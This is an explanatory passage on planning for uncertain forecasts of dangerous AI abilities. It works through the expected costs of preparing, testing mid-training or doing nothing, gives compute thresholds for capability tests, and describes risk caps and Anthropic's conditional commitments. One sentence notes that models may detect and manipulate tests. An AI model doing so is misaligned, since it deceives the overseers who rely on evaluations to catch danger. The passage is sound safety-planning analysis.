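The developer has a test of such break-ins and treats a score of 50 percent as dangerous. A curve fitted to smaller models predicts 30 percent, and past errors had a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of reaching 50 percent is about 2.3 percent, so preparing isn't worth the money. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the chance is 16 percent and preparing is worthwhile, although the forecast is still 30 percent. A larger standard deviation raises the probability of danger whenever the forecast is below the danger level. If the curve had predicted 70 percent, the larger standard deviation would have lowered the probability from 98 to 84 percent, and the developer should have prepared in either case.

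The curve assumes that methods stay the same. Suppose the developer also has a list of 20 earlier cases in which a curve put an ability out of the next model's reach. In three of them, a new method brought the ability in time anyway. That record gives a probability of 15 percent. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (0.977 × 0.85) ≈ 17 percent

The developer could also test the model halfway through training and prepare only if the test raises an alarm. Suppose the test costs $1 million, gives timely warning in 80 percent of the cases where the ability will emerge, and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the others. The table shows the expected cost of each plan, including damage.

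| Source of the probability | Probability | Do nothing | Prepare now | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, narrow error band | 2.3% | $2.3 million | $10 million | $2.6 million |
| Curve, wide error band | 15.9% | $15.9 million | $10 million | $6.3 million |
| Record of similar cases | 15.0% | $15.0 million | $10 million | $6.1 million |
| Both, narrow band | 16.9% | $16.9 million | $10 million | $6.6 million |
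| Both, wide band | 28.5% | $28.5 million | $10 million | $9.7 million |

Without a test, the developer's choice depends on which forecast it trusts. If a test is available, testing first is the cheapest plan in four rows and costs only $0.3 million more than the cheapest plan in the remaining row. But if the test caught only 20 percent of real cases, testing first would cost $15.7 million in the fourth row, and the developer should prepare at once. Anthropic acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, so the catch rate could realistically be well below 80 percent.

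The 15 percent figure is also uncertain, because three cases out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent. If a stricter judge accepted only one of the three, the figure would fall to 5 percent, and the record alone would not justify preparing. Real planners are in a worse position, because nobody has compiled a representative list.

A good decision will often look like a waste. If the probability is 17 percent and the developer can't test, it should prepare now, even though it won't need the preparation about five times out of six. Shah and colleagues describe the same problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which work on severe risks has to begin before there is clear evidence of the abilities that would cause them.

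### Planning for forecasts that may be wrong

A planner should forecast whether an ability will arrive separately from how it will be achieved. As with MATH, an ability can arrive soon even if larger models of the same kind would never achieve it. In the example, the curve covers larger models and the record covers new methods. Leaving out the record lowers the estimate from 17 to 2 percent.

The same reasoning suggests using several triggers for direct tests of ability. Growth in compute is a sensible one, but a change in training method should also count, even if the model is no larger than the last. The passage of time should count too, because people keep finding better ways to use a finished model. A developer should run the tests with the best available prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and where possible should increase inference compute until performance stops improving. Otherwise,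 the result will understate what the model can do for a determined user.

Margins need to be large. Suppose a curve says that a dangerous ability will appear at 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training. Heim and Koessler report that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Taking the upper figure, and allowing for one year of threefold gains in efficiency, testing should begin at

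10²⁶ / (20 × 3) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is close to the level that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the most cautious option, while warning that it may burden developers unnecessarily. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, such a run costs about $1.2 million, so many organizations could afford one. A threshold this low makes sense only if the first duty is light, such as a notification and a short automated test. More demanding duties should depend on the test results.

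Before accepting that a model has a safety property, planners should require evidence from the model itself and from people trying to make it fail. Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" at each level of danger, because it can't yet say in detail which tests or safeguards will be enough. This standard is flexible, but Anthropic admits that people can disagree about what makes an argument strong. An argument based on a trend should at least include evidence that the property has improved under attack, not just on average.

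Finally, planners can choose what happens when a forecast turns out to be wrong. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules that fix how compute is divided with rules that cap risk. If a government orders a pause of a set length, or reserves a set share of compute for safety research, later AI systems arrive on the same dates however well that research goes, and they are more dangerous if it goes badly. Under a cap on risk, developers have to wait until the danger is low enough, so disappointing research causes delay instead. A cap is safer in this respect, but someone has to estimate the risk, partly from the same uncertain forecasts.

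A cap is also hard for one company to keep on its own. Until 2026, Anthropic promised to hold the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped the unconditional promise because a careful company that paused might leave the lead to less careful ones. It now commits to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. That commitment therefore also depends on a forecast of what its competitors will be able to do.
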